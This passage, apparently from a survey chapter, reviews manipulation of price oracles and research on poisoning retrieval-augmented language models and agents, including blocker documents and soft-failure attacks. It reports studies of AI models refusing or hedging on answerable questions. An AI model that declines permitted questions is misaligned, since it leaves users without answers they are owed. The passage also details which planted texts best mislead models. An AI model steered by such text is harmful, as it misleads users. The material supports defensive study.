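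A lender needed to know how much money it would take to move MNGO's price, and how much selling all the collateral would raise. Even an accurate price feed supplies neither figure. In 2020, samczsun had advised developers to ask, before choosing an oracle, whether a token trades heavily enough to accept. A platform can also cap how much anyone may borrow against a thinly traded token, though this turns away some honest borrowers.

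Eisenberg admitted to the trades but maintained that they were legal, and he returned $67 million in a settlement with Mango's token holders. A New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions. TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* gives two grounds. The commodities charges failed because Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico and prosecutors hadn't shown enough of a connection to New York to bring the charges there. The wire fraud charge failed because prosecutors hadn't proved that he had made a material misrepresentation. According to the law firm WeirFoulds, the judge reasoned that Mango's smart contract was automatic, so Eisenberg could not have influenced it with false representations.

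The ruling on venue leaves open whether the trades amounted to unlawful manipulation. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the court assessed the MNGO trades on other platforms by their effect on the broader market, not by Mango's own rules. The wire fraud ruling, however, shows that a law about lies fits this kind of attack poorly, because Eisenberg caused the program to misvalue the collateral without making a false statement.

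### Losses and defences up to 2026

Price oracles were an early weak point in DeFi. In November 2020, Oosthoek collected 20 DeFi security incidents, including flaws that researchers reported before anyone exploited them. Nine involved a price oracle, and in six of those the project lost money. The largest of these losses was at Harvest Finance in October 2020, which samczsun puts at more than $33 million. Bai and colleagues later counted 36 flash-loan attacks among the 200 costliest attacks in an industry database, with combined losses above $418 million. That figure doesn't measure total losses from false prices, because it excludes cases like Mango, where the attacker didn't need a flash loan, and can include attacks that used flash loans for other purposes.

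Large platforms now rely much more on networks of reporters. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (Xiong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes two main designs. Chainlink's operators post a new price whenever the price has moved by a set amount or a set time has passed. Pyth, Chainlink's largest rival, collects prices from more than 90 providers and lets a program fetch a signed price when it needs one, with delays of 300 to 400 milliseconds. Posting prices is simpler for developers but slower and more expensive, while fetching them passes the cost to the user.

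Xiong and colleagues also combined several of the older defences, including smoothing over time, a weighted average of sources and a circuit breaker that adapts to the market. In simulated attacks, this reduced the price error from 55.56% to less than 5%. The simulations covered common attacks on a single price, so they provide little evidence of how well the defences would work against a buyer who moves every market at once, as Eisenberg did.

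Reliance on a single source has caused even larger losses outside price feeds. On 18 April 2026, thieves took between $290 million and $293 million from KelpDAO, a DeFi platform (Miller, 2026, *Analysis of the April 2026 KelpDAO LayerZero Exploit*). KelpDAO used LayerZero, which carries messages between blockchains and has verifiers confirm them. LayerZero has since announced that it will no longer sign messages for any application that depends on one verifier. OpenZeppelin's *Lessons from KelpDAO Hack* relays advice from a group of security responders to run verifiers under separate owners, compare data from several independent gateways and treat any mismatch as a possible attack.

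### When a vote supplies the answer

Some questions can't be settled by looking up a price. A prediction market, for example, sells contracts that pay out if an event happens, so someone has to decide whether it did. Polymarket, one of the largest, leaves many disputed cases to holders of a token called UMA, whose votes are weighted by the number of tokens they commit.

In March 2025 Polymarket had a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April, and traders had bet about $7 million on it. The token holders settled it as "yes", although the two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April. Polymarket's users accused one large holder of forcing the result with about 5 million tokens spread over three accounts, roughly a quarter of the votes cast. Polymarket acknowledged that the outcome contradicted its guidance to voters but refused refunds,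 saying the market had not malfunctioned.

Splitting the tokens among three accounts added no voting power, since the system counts tokens rather than people, but it made one opinion look like three. The voting rules also make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct. UMA holders lose a small part of their stake if they vote against the majority, which is meant to discourage careless or dishonest votes. The same penalty gives a voter who expects a large holder to vote "yes" a reason to vote "yes" too, regardless of what happened in Ukraine.

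### How far the comparison with agents goes

The bZx attacker had the same limited powers as someone who poisons an agent's search results, and bZx's collateral rule set a threshold, like the booking agent's 80%. Both systems can also count two readings of the same underlying fact as two independent checks on it.

Trading agents face the same problem. *TradeTrap* (2025) ran language-model trading agents on historical US stock data and corrupted one part of the system at a time, including the market information the agents received. Corrupting a single part could distort an agent's later decisions, leaving its money in a few oversized positions and causing large losses. The study used models older than the current generation, and it tracked the agents' portfolios but not how confident the agents were.

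An AI agent can doubt a price, whereas bZx's program received a number and had nothing to compare it with. "Nobody with common sense would've bought sUSD at these inflated rates," Mudit wrote at the time. An agent may know that sUSD is supposed to be worth a dollar and weigh that against the feed. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the token has really risen to $2.60, and a 1 in 100 chance that a feed would show this figure through error or manipulation. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the price is real are then about 1 to 10, or roughly 9%. The agent should check another source before lending, and on that day any other platform would have shown it a rate of 268.30 sUSD per ETH.

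Agents may not do this, and GPT-5 hardly did in *The Synthetic Web*. An agent may also have no prior knowledge to compare with a report. MNGO, for example, had no target price, and an agent that checked three exchanges during Eisenberg's purchases would have found that their prices agreed.

An agent's uncertainty is also harder to audit than a smart contract's rules. Anyone can read the contract, work out how far a price must move before the contract makes a bad loan, and estimate the cost of moving it that far from the depth of the pools. Nobody can calculate how many web pages would change an agent's answer, and publishing another page costs almost nothing.

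False prices also attract traders who profit from correcting them. Qin and colleagues estimate that after the first bZx attack, a trader could have made about $286,000 by bringing the price on Uniswap back to normal. Nobody earns a similar reward for correcting a false web page, so it can stay up for as long as its author likes.

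## Poisoned search results that change an agent's verdict

A false web page can mislead an agent only if a search returns the page and the model then bases its answer on it. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) designed an influential attack on retrieval-augmented generation to meet both conditions. They assumed an attacker who could add a few texts to a document collection but could not read the collection or query the model. For each question, the attacker chose a wrong answer and added five texts supporting it. They tested the attack on three collections, of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts, and counted it as successful whenever the system's reply contained the attacker's answer.

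The attack succeeded 88% to 99% of the time across three sets of 100 questions and eight models, even when the attacker had no access to the retrieval program. Without an attack, the default system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly. The models, which included GPT-4 and PaLM 2, are now several generations old.

Both retrieval and content mattered. On Natural Questions, texts that the system nearly always retrieved but that didn't argue for an answer worked at most 3% of the time. Zou and colleagues also tried false texts that they hadn't made easier to find. The system retrieved only about half of these, and they worked 69% of the time. On HotpotQA it retrieved nearly all of them, and they worked every time.

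Five planted texts among 2.7 million could work because the system passed only the five best matches to the model. On Natural Questions, an average of 4.8 of those five were planted. The model's input therefore contained almost nothing that contradicted the false answer, and it repeated that answer, which models can wrongly treat as confirmation. When the system passed on more than five texts, the extra ones were genuine and the attack's success rate fell.

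### Competition from correct documents

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested how poisoning attacks perform when honest documents are more plentiful. For each of five standard question sets, they made two larger versions of the collection by adding more texts that contained the correct answers. The table shows their results for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the model.

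| Collection | Planted texts among the five retrieved | Attacker's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8 | 62% | 27% |
| More correct texts | 2.4 | 11% | 65% |
| Many more correct texts | 1.0 | 3% | 89% |

The attack succeeded less often than in the original study even on the original collection, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the different model. The larger drop came from adding correct texts, which pushed some planted texts out of the top five and gave the model correct information to compare with those that remained. In the middle row, almost half of what the model read was false, but it gave the attacker's answer only 11% of the time.

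In the original collection, the top five results for most questions included only one correct text. The early success rates therefore apply best to questions that few legitimate sources answer. Changing the model made less difference than adding correct texts. With the original collection, ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave the attacker's answer 54% to 76% of the time.

Later attacks needed fewer texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, a version of this attack still succeeded 50% of the time in the middle-sized collection and 20% in the largest.

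*One Shot Dominance* (2025) also tested a single false document per question. The attack's average success rate across six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, was 78% to 87%, depending on the question set. With only one document, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 45% to 60% of questions.

The study then varied the share of correct documents, using 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory. It compared two kinds of false documents, those with only the answer changed and those made to look more credible. The table gives the average success rate for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

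| Share of correct documents | Only the answer changed | Made to look more credible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32% | 61% |
| 67% | 13% | 45% |
| 75% | 9% | 45% |

Even when most documents were correct, the more credible-looking of the two kinds of false document led the models to the false answer nearly half the time, so the models were not simply following the majority. They probably already knew the correct answers to these questions.

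All of these studies count changed answers, but none measures confidence. A reply that states the attacker's answer as fact and one that calls it likely can both count as a success, although only the first might lead an agent to act without asking. The wider field has the same gap. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval-augmented generation, sorts them by whether they damage accuracy, privacy or fairness and has no category for confidence.

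### The POTEMKIN experiments

In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested agents that call tools in steps. Their program, POTEMKIN, sits between an agent and its tools and changes what the tools return. The simulated attacker cannot change the model or its instructions. The researchers ran more than 11,000 tasks with five agents, all built on models from 2024.

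In about half of the runs, an agent searched for evidence on a claim and gave a verdict. The 150 claims came from AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims for testing fact-checkers. POTEMKIN made 10%, 30% or 50% of the passages false, a share the researchers call contamination.

Their main measure is the drift rate:

drift rate = wrong verdicts / all verdicts given

The drift rate excludes abstentions. If an agent declines to judge 20 of 100 claims and gets 40 right and 40 wrong, its drift rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%. This separates an agent that commits to a false verdict from one that recognizes it cannot tell.

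Zhan and colleagues describe these errors as confident, but the drift rate excludes only claims the agent declines to judge, so a hesitant wrong verdict counts as much as a certain one. This exclusion also makes the drift rate miss false uncertainty, as the calibration scores do.

The table gives each agent's error rate without an attack and its drift rate at each contamination level.

| Agent | No attack | 10% | 30% | 50% |
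|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 37.3% | 54.7% | 58.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0% | 29.3% | 43.3% | 36.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.4% | 33.3% | 58.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.8% | 71.1% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7% | 34.7% | 50.7% | 66.2% |
| Overall | 7.9% | 40.2% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

One false passage in ten raised the overall error rate from 7.9% to 40.2%, while four more raised it only to 57.9%. But when only one passage was false, the other nine did not necessarily support the correct verdict, since a search can return pages with little information about the claim.

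Zhan and colleagues conclude that the effect levels off after 30% contamination, which is true of the overall figures but not of every agent. Most cells are based on about 150 verdicts, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight points. The small changes for GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen could easily be chance, but DeepSeek-V3's rise from 50.7% to 66.2% probably isn't.

A separate test varied the writing style of the false passages, with these drift rates:

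| Agent | News | Formal | Rumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 46.7% | 38.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.7% | 26.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 51.3% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4% | 66.3% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.7% | 44.0% | 36.7% |
| Overall | 54.8% | 42.4% | 36.9% |

Neutral news prose misled all five agents more often than formal writing full of citations and statistics, which was usually more effective than informal, hedged rumour. The researchers suggest that training has taught models to distrust openly persuasive text. They did not test this explanation, and the news versions may simply have stated the false claim more plainly.

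These rates apply only when the agent receives the false passages, because POTEMKIN delivers them itself. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) points out that an agent may never retrieve a planted page, or may see it in the search results without seeing the false claim.

Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* tested search agents built on the open models gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B with 641 hard questions, each paired with a false document. When the researchers placed the false document directly in the search results, about 80% of the final answers matched the attacker's. When the larger model had to find it among more than 100,000 honest documents, 22.9% of its answers did.

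Even the lower success rate, 22.9%, includes cases where one wrong answer replaced another. The larger model's accuracy fell by 12.9 points, from 21.9% to 9.0%, so at least ten points of the attack's success rate probably came from questions the agent would have got wrong anyway.

### Whether agents punish honest hedging

Zhan and colleagues also tested whether cautious wording changes an agent's verdict. They prepared pairs of texts of nearly equal length that made the same claim, one in hedged language ("results suggest") and one in confident language ("results prove"). Agents misjudged 14.5% of true claims when the wording was hedged and 6.8% when it was confident. Hedging did not clearly help them spot false claims, which they misjudged 43.1% of the time with hedged wording and 45.7% with confident wording.

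The researchers call this the "punishment of honesty". They warn that an attacker could get agents to reject a true claim by making it sound less certain, without telling them anything false.

The evidence for this reading is limited because the published percentages imply only about 15 claims per agent for each combination of truth and wording. The table shows the number of errors, calculated from those percentages.

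| Agent | True, hedged | True, confident | False, hedged | False, confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 6 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Llama-3-70B | 4 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 of 10 | 1 of 14 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 10 of 69 | 5 of 73 | 31 of 72 | 32 of 70 |

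The main result is a difference between ten errors and five, and it comes entirely from Llama and DeepSeek. GPT-4o and Claude showed no difference, and Qwen made its only error on a confident claim. A standard comparison of the two totals gives a p-value of about 0.14, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. The researchers used a matched-pairs test, which can be more sensitive, but do not report its p-value. If all five agents judged the same 15 or so claims, one awkwardly worded pair could also account for several of the errors.

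The much larger test of writing styles gives some reason to doubt the other half of the result. Agents adopted false claims least often when the passages read like hedged rumour. Those passages were also informal and vague, so the hedging may not have been the reason agents adopted fewer false claims.

An agent should gain less confidence from "results suggest" than from "results prove", because the first phrase usually signals weaker evidence. But it would be a mistake to call a claim false just because its source words it cautiously. A test could distinguish these responses by recording the agent's confidence as well as its verdict.

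### Newer agents

Zhan and colleagues later repeated the test at 50% contamination with five newer agents, giving each 100 tasks. The average drift rate was 42.5%, compared with 58.4% for the original five. Four of the newer agents have a predecessor in the first group.

| Older agent | Drift rate | Newer agent | Drift rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% |
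| GPT-4o | 58.0% | GPT-5.2 | 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2% | Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% |

The fifth agent, Kimi-K2.5, had a drift rate of 48.1%. Each agent had 81 to 99 valid runs, so the margins of error are about ten points. The improvement is clear for the GPT and Qwen models but could be due to chance for Claude. Even the best agent was wrong in about a quarter of its verdicts, and newer models have since overtaken all five.

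In Shah and Ozgur's *Synthetic Web* tests, a single false top result cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. The tests used 587 questions about invented worlds, left after the researchers removed any that GPT-5 could answer without searching. GPT-5 therefore couldn't check the false page against memory, as an agent judging real claims often can. But it could have checked other pages, since it was allowed up to 100 rounds of tool use. Several articles supported each true claim, while the false claim typically appeared in only one.

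POTEMKIN also tested an attack that wastes an agent's effort without needing to change its beliefs. During literature searches, the agents found fake papers that cited one another in loops. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 entered these loops in about 95% of runs, DeepSeek-V3 in 75% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25%. Once inside, they spent roughly half to three quarters of their lookups on fake papers. Llama entered the loops in only 5.6% of runs, but it rarely followed references at all. The researchers argue that resisting false passages and avoiding these loops are separate skills, and that agents good at one are often bad at the other. The second claim looks doubtful, because among the four agents that used the tools properly, Claude did best on both tests and Qwen did worst on both. The newer agents entered the loops in 72.7% of runs on average.

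### Whether an agent's uncertainty reveals the attack

If an agent became less sure whenever someone tampered with its evidence, its uncertainty would warn the user. *Injecting Falsehoods* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2025) reports a signal of this kind, but in a model that answers from memory without searching. The attacker intercepts the user's question and adds an instruction to answer wrongly, a relevant false statement or an unrelated statement.

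The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, all older than the current generation. They used only questions that each model had answered correctly without interference, and measured uncertainty from the answer's token probabilities. Compromised answers were more uncertain than answers that stayed correct despite the attack.

For each model, they trained classifiers on these measures to tell attacked questions from ordinary ones. The score below is the probability that a classifier rates a random attacked question as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so random guessing would score 50%.

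| Added text | Average detection score |
|---|---|
| Instruction to answer wrongly | 94.8% |
| Relevant false statement | 86.7% |
| Unrelated statement | 89% |

A classifier that had to recognize all three attacks did worse than these specialized ones.

Of the three attacks, the relevant false statement most resembles a poisoned page and was the hardest to detect. It also had little effect on average uncertainty. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, entropy (how widely a model spreads its probability over possible words) was 0.34 without an attack, 0.78 with the instruction to answer wrongly, and 0.30 with the false statement. For Phi-3.5-mini, the false statement lowered entropy on all three question sets.

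This is probably because an instruction to be wrong leaves the model many answers to choose from, while a false statement supplies one. The classifiers could still find patterns that these averages hide, but they were trained on examples of the same attack, which a defender facing a new attack would not have.

Even a fairly good alarm would be hard to use if attacks were rare. Suppose it catches 80% of attacked questions and wrongly flags 20% of ordinary ones, which is roughly consistent with a score of 86.7%. If 1 question in 100 is attacked, then 10,000 questions will produce 80 correct alarms and 1,980 false ones, so only about 4% of the alarms will be correct.

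An agent may become more confident when the false text comes from a document. In Salesforce's tests, agents that encountered a poisoned page reported higher confidence and made fewer searches. They often searched for evidence supporting the page's answer, found none and gave that answer anyway. An alarm based on low confidence would miss these cases.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) measured confidence more closely, in a system that answers questions about building regulations. Poisoning the system's documents lowered its accuracy by 21.6 percentage points. The share of strongly worded answers fell by only 4.3 points, which could be due to chance, and the system hedged no more often than before.

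In a second test, the model rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

| Documents | Answers rated 5 | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95% | 91.4% |
| Poisoned | 75% | 61.6% |

An operator who watches many answers might notice the fall from 95% to 75% and realize that something has changed. A user still would not know which answers to distrust, because with poisoned documents the probability that a correct answer got a higher rating than a wrong one was 0.489, about the same as chance.

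Suppose an agent acts only on answers it rates 5 and asks for help with the rest. Out of 100 questions, it would act on 95 with clean documents and be wrong on about 8 of those. With poisoned documents, it would ask for help more often and act on only 75, but it would be wrong on about 29 of those, more than three times as many.

Defences can act on the retrieved documents instead of relying on the model to express doubt. TrustRAG, the most effective defence in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, filters suspicious texts and makes other changes to the system. On the original Natural Questions collection, it cut the PoisonedRAG attack's success rate from 62% to 5% and raised accuracy under attack from 27% to 68%. Some other defences guarantee their answers as long as the attacker controls only a limited number of passages.

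Making an agent more suspicious can make it worse at ordinary tasks. In a small test of defences, Zhan and colleagues told agents to scrutinize what their tools returned. The success rate of false passages fell from 41% to 14%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed also fell, from 83% to 54%. A filter that rejected unusual-looking text did worse on both measures, with false passages succeeding 22% of the time and agents completing 48% of ordinary tasks.

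## Documents that make a system hedge or decline to answer

An attacker can hide a fact by making a system decline to answer, or answer so vaguely that the user learns nothing, without making it give a false answer. Security engineers call this an attack on availability because it takes away something the system would otherwise provide, in this case an answer that the legitimate sources contain.

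Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, give some ordinary motives for making a system decline to answer. A business owner may want to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries, and someone with a criminal record may want to keep it out of answers about them. They also argue that an attack is harder to notice when it causes a refusal than when it causes a wrong answer, because a refusal makes no claim that a user could check against other sources, and models decline so often that one more refusal looks normal.

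### One document that blocks an answer

Shafran and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration of such an attack, using planted texts they called blocker documents. They assumed an attacker who could add and edit one document, ask the system questions and read its replies. The attacker knew the exact wording of the target question, but not which language model or retrieval program the system used, and could not see or change any other document. The main version of the attack gave the model no commands, so it was not prompt injection.

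The researchers took 100 questions from Natural Questions and 100 from MS-MARCO, which is built on web documents from the Bing search engine. The system passed the five best-matching documents to the model, so a blocker usually appeared with four genuine ones. An attack succeeded if the system answered the question before the blocker was added but not afterwards. The table covers 12 combinations of question set, retrieval program and type of refusal.

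| Model | Average success rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 65% | 58–72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58% | 44–73% |
| Llama-2-13B | 55% | 51–60% |
| Vicuna-7B | 46% | 41–54% |
| Vicuna-13B | 40% | 31–50% |
| Mistral-7B | 36% | 28–45% |

The system never retrieved a blocker for any question except the one it targeted, so an operator who spot-checked the system with other questions would have noticed nothing.

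This precision also made the attack fragile. When the researchers reworded the questions, the success rate fell to between 2% and 16%. Blockers prepared for the six small models worked only 0% to 13% of the time on larger ones, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Blockers prepared for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash stopped three, one and three out of ten answers, respectively, which is too few answers to conclude much about large models. All of these models are older than the current generation.

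Safety scores did not predict which models would resist the attack. Llama-2-7B scored higher than the two other models of its size on DecodingTrust, a benchmark of trustworthiness, and ranked first or joint first on two other safety benchmarks, yet it was the easiest of all six models to block. Shafran and colleagues suggest that such scores partly reward a reluctance to answer, which the attack exploits. Llama-2-7B's result shows that a good safety score does not guarantee resistance, but too few models were tested to show that safer models are generally easier to block.

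In the poisoning benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, blockers lost most of their effect in the enlarged collections, as PoisonedRAG had. With GPT-4o-mini, three versions of the attack stopped 59% to 87% of answers on the original Natural Questions collection, but only 1% to 5% on the larger ones. The retrieval scores imply that about four of the five retrieved passages were planted with the original collection, and about one or fewer with the larger ones. The blockers therefore failed mostly because legitimate documents outranked them, so the result is weaker evidence of how a model responds to a blocker once it has read it.

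Even on the original collection, InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, which change how the system prompts the model and handles its passages, cut the success rate to between 0% and 8%. They barely helped against PoisonedRAG, which still succeeded 57% to 58% of the time. The difference is probably that a blocker contains no rival answer, so if the system pushes the model to look for an answer, the model can still find the right one in a legitimate passage or in its own memory.

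The evidence on filtering is contradictory. Shafran and colleagues measured perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. Blockers averaged 291 and legitimate documents 16, so a filter could separate them almost perfectly. But in the benchmark, a perplexity filter made no difference to blockers. A filter's results depend on the cut-off the operator chooses, which may explain the disagreement.

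### Replies that commit to nothing

In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call soft failures, fluent replies that stay on topic but commit to nothing. These are harder for a user to notice than open refusals. In one example, a user asked where the film *The Great Outdoors* takes place. With clean sources, the system answered Bass Lake, California. With one planted document, it mentioned Bass Lake alongside two other lakes, said that the records conflicted and advised the user to consult several sources.

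Counting refusals would miss the evasive reply about Bass Lake, and so would checking for the right answer. The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 mini give every reply an answer utility score, based on whether the reply resolves the question, how specific its facts are, and how much of it is useful information rather than padding. The direct reply scored 5.0 and the evasive one 2.8. One range of scores counts as a soft failure and another as an open refusal.

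The attacker again had one document per question and could see only the system's replies. The researchers used 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FiQA, which covers financial advice. They chose questions that the system answered properly when nobody had tampered with its sources. Each cell gives the rate of soft failures, then the rate of open refusals.

| Question set | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
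|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 92%, 1% | 88%, 2% | 82%, 0% |
| FiQA | 98%, 0% | 98%, 0% | 94%, 0% |
| HotpotQA | 80%, 14% | 82%, 14% | 82%, 4% |

In every combination, soft failures exceeded 79% and open refusals stayed below 15%. The FiQA figures are the least surprising, because good financial advice often depends on circumstances. Even attacks that other researchers had designed for different purposes produced soft failures on 68% to 89% of FiQA questions. The other two sets mostly ask for definite facts, so they are better tests of whether a document can stop a system from giving a clear answer.

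The soft-failure rate on Natural Questions ranged from 81% to 91%, depending on which of four models graded the replies. Four graduate students graded 50 replies from each question set without knowing which ones came from attacked systems. The rates they found were within 2.5 percentage points of GPT-4.1 mini's.

These documents often worked on models they had not been prepared for, unlike the blockers. Documents prepared for the three open models caused soft failures in 65% to 67% of replies from GPT-4.1 mini, 71% to 73% from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 45% to 49% from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a separate test, two small Qwen models had rates of 41% to 54% on the factual sets, well below Llama-3-8B's 79% to 84%. The spread between models suggests that training affects the failure rate. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

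### Defences that missed the soft failures

The simple defences that had worked against blockers did little here. On Natural Questions, the perplexity filter was barely better than chance. On FiQA, the planted documents looked more natural than the genuine ones, so a filter for odd text would have removed the wrong documents. Rewording the question lowered the soft-failure rate on Natural Questions only from 97% to 91%.

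Passing up to ten passages to the model did not help either. With ten, the rate was 92% to 99% on Natural Questions. But this test used the original collection, which has few correct texts, so it shows only that extra passages don't help when they don't address the question. The researchers did not repeat the test on the enlarged collections, where most blockers had failed.

They also tested three defences based on meaning. Self-RAG uses a model trained to criticize its own retrieval and answers. Chain-of-Verification has the model check its draft with follow-up questions, and citation checking tests whether the cited passages support the reply. The table again lists soft failures first and open refusals second, with Llama-2-7B as the undefended model.

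| Defence | Natural Questions | FiQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91%, 0% | 95%, 0% | 82%, 4% |
| Self-RAG | 67%, 9% | 68%, 24% | 60%, 25% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 62%, 1% | 77%, 0% | 57%, 8% |
| Citation checking | 86%, 0% | 93%, 0% | 82%, 5% |

On HotpotQA, users lost 86% of their answers to vague replies or refusals without a defence, and 85% with Self-RAG. Self-RAG mainly turned vague replies into refusals, so it looks more effective if only vague replies are counted. Refusals are easier to notice, but they still leave the user without an answer. Chain-of-Verification recovered more answers, although users still lost well over half on every dataset.

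Citation checking failed because, when a planted document contains the claim that records conflict, a reply that repeats the claim has an accurate citation.

### How training for caution helps an attacker

Developers train models to hedge or decline when they lack good evidence, because otherwise the models often make up answers and state them confidently. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues argue that soft-failure attacks use this training against the user. The attacker supplies an apparent reason for doubt, and the model hedges or declines as its developers intended it to do when the doubt is real. Hedged wording in a source may have a similar effect. Zhan and colleagues' agents rejected true claims somewhat more often when the text hedged, but the difference could be due to chance.

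Retrieved passages can make models decline to answer even when no attacker is involved. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, gave Llama and Qwen models of about 7 billion parameters ten passages that resembled the question but did not answer it. The models then declined questions they could have answered correctly from memory. When one of the ten passages was useful, the models were much better calibrated on the answers they did give. In English, one version of the Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.192 to 0.026.

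The same study compared two ways of training models to decline. R-tuning teaches the model to say it doesn't know when asked a question it used to get wrong. This made unnecessary refusals worse. In-context fine-tuning includes both useful and useless passages in the training examples and teaches the model to decline only when it cannot get the answer from either the passages or its memory. This reduced unnecessary refusals, but Zhou and colleagues warn that better refusals did not always bring better calibration or more correct answers.

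Attackers can also exploit a model's caution about harmful content. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused harmless questions much more often as the number of retrieved passages with harmful content increased, while Qwen-1.5-7B was much less affected. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) used such refusals as an attack, blocking 79% of answers to HotpotQA questions with GPT-4 and 95% with GPT-3.5. Both GPT models are several generations old.

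### The cost of never declining

If a model always answered, no document could make it openly refuse, but it would also answer questions that have no answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions concerned the future, lacked necessary details or rested on a false premise, as in asking how many eggs tigers lay.

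Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. The models correctly declined 54.7% of the unanswerable questions without search and 47.7% with it. Much of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell by more than 30 points. The other eight changed by between −5.9 and +0.5 points.

Xie and colleagues also found that models declined unanswerable questions more often when the search results included negative evidence, such as statements of uncertainty or contradictions. This behaviour is useful when the evidence is genuine, but the soft-failure attack also relies on it.

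Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, measured how often more than 30 models refused answerable questions and how often they failed to refuse when they should have. They took questions that leading models could answer and added a flaw to the question or passage. A slight flaw left the question answerable, while a serious one should have made the model refuse. GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the time when it should have, but it wrongly refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. Across models, the two error rates had a correlation of −0.78, so models that made fewer mistakes of one kind usually made more of the other.

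The booking example's costs, $100 for a mistake and $20 for asking a person, show when so much caution would be worthwhile. Suppose that a model that always answers gets every answerable question right, and that a cautious model has GPT-4o's error rates, taking the wrong refusals as 60%. If p is the share of unanswerable questions, the expected costs per question are:

- always answering: 100p
- cautious: (1 − p) × 0.60 × 20 + p × (0.043 × 100 + 0.957 × 20) = 12 + 11.4p

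The cautious model is cheaper only if p is above about 14%. At 10%, 100 questions would cost $1,000 with the model that always answers and about $1,314 with the cautious one. An attacker can make the cautious model more expensive by causing more refusals, or the other model more expensive by planting false answers. The right balance therefore depends on the questions and on which attack the operator expects.

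### Real disagreement and claimed disagreement

Hedging is correct when sources really do conflict, as they often do. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding that 25% of unambiguous open-domain questions brought back contradictory evidence. It also cites evidence that leading models often ignored such conflicts and answered too confidently. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes the same tendency in models that judge claims. They often choose a side even though the rules allow them to report that the evidence conflicts.

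Models seem to miss many real conflicts between sources, yet planting a statement that the sources disagree can make them hedge. They may be responding more to words about disagreement than to disagreement itself. In Liu and colleagues' tests, two passages supporting a wrong answer hardly changed the models' confidence, which fits this explanation. But these studies used different models and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

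A defender needs a system that can distinguish a real conflict between passages from a merely claimed one. In a real conflict about the film, one passage would place it at Bass Lake and another at Lake Arrowhead. In a merely claimed conflict, every passage that names a location would name Bass Lake, and another passage would contain only a claim that the records disagree.

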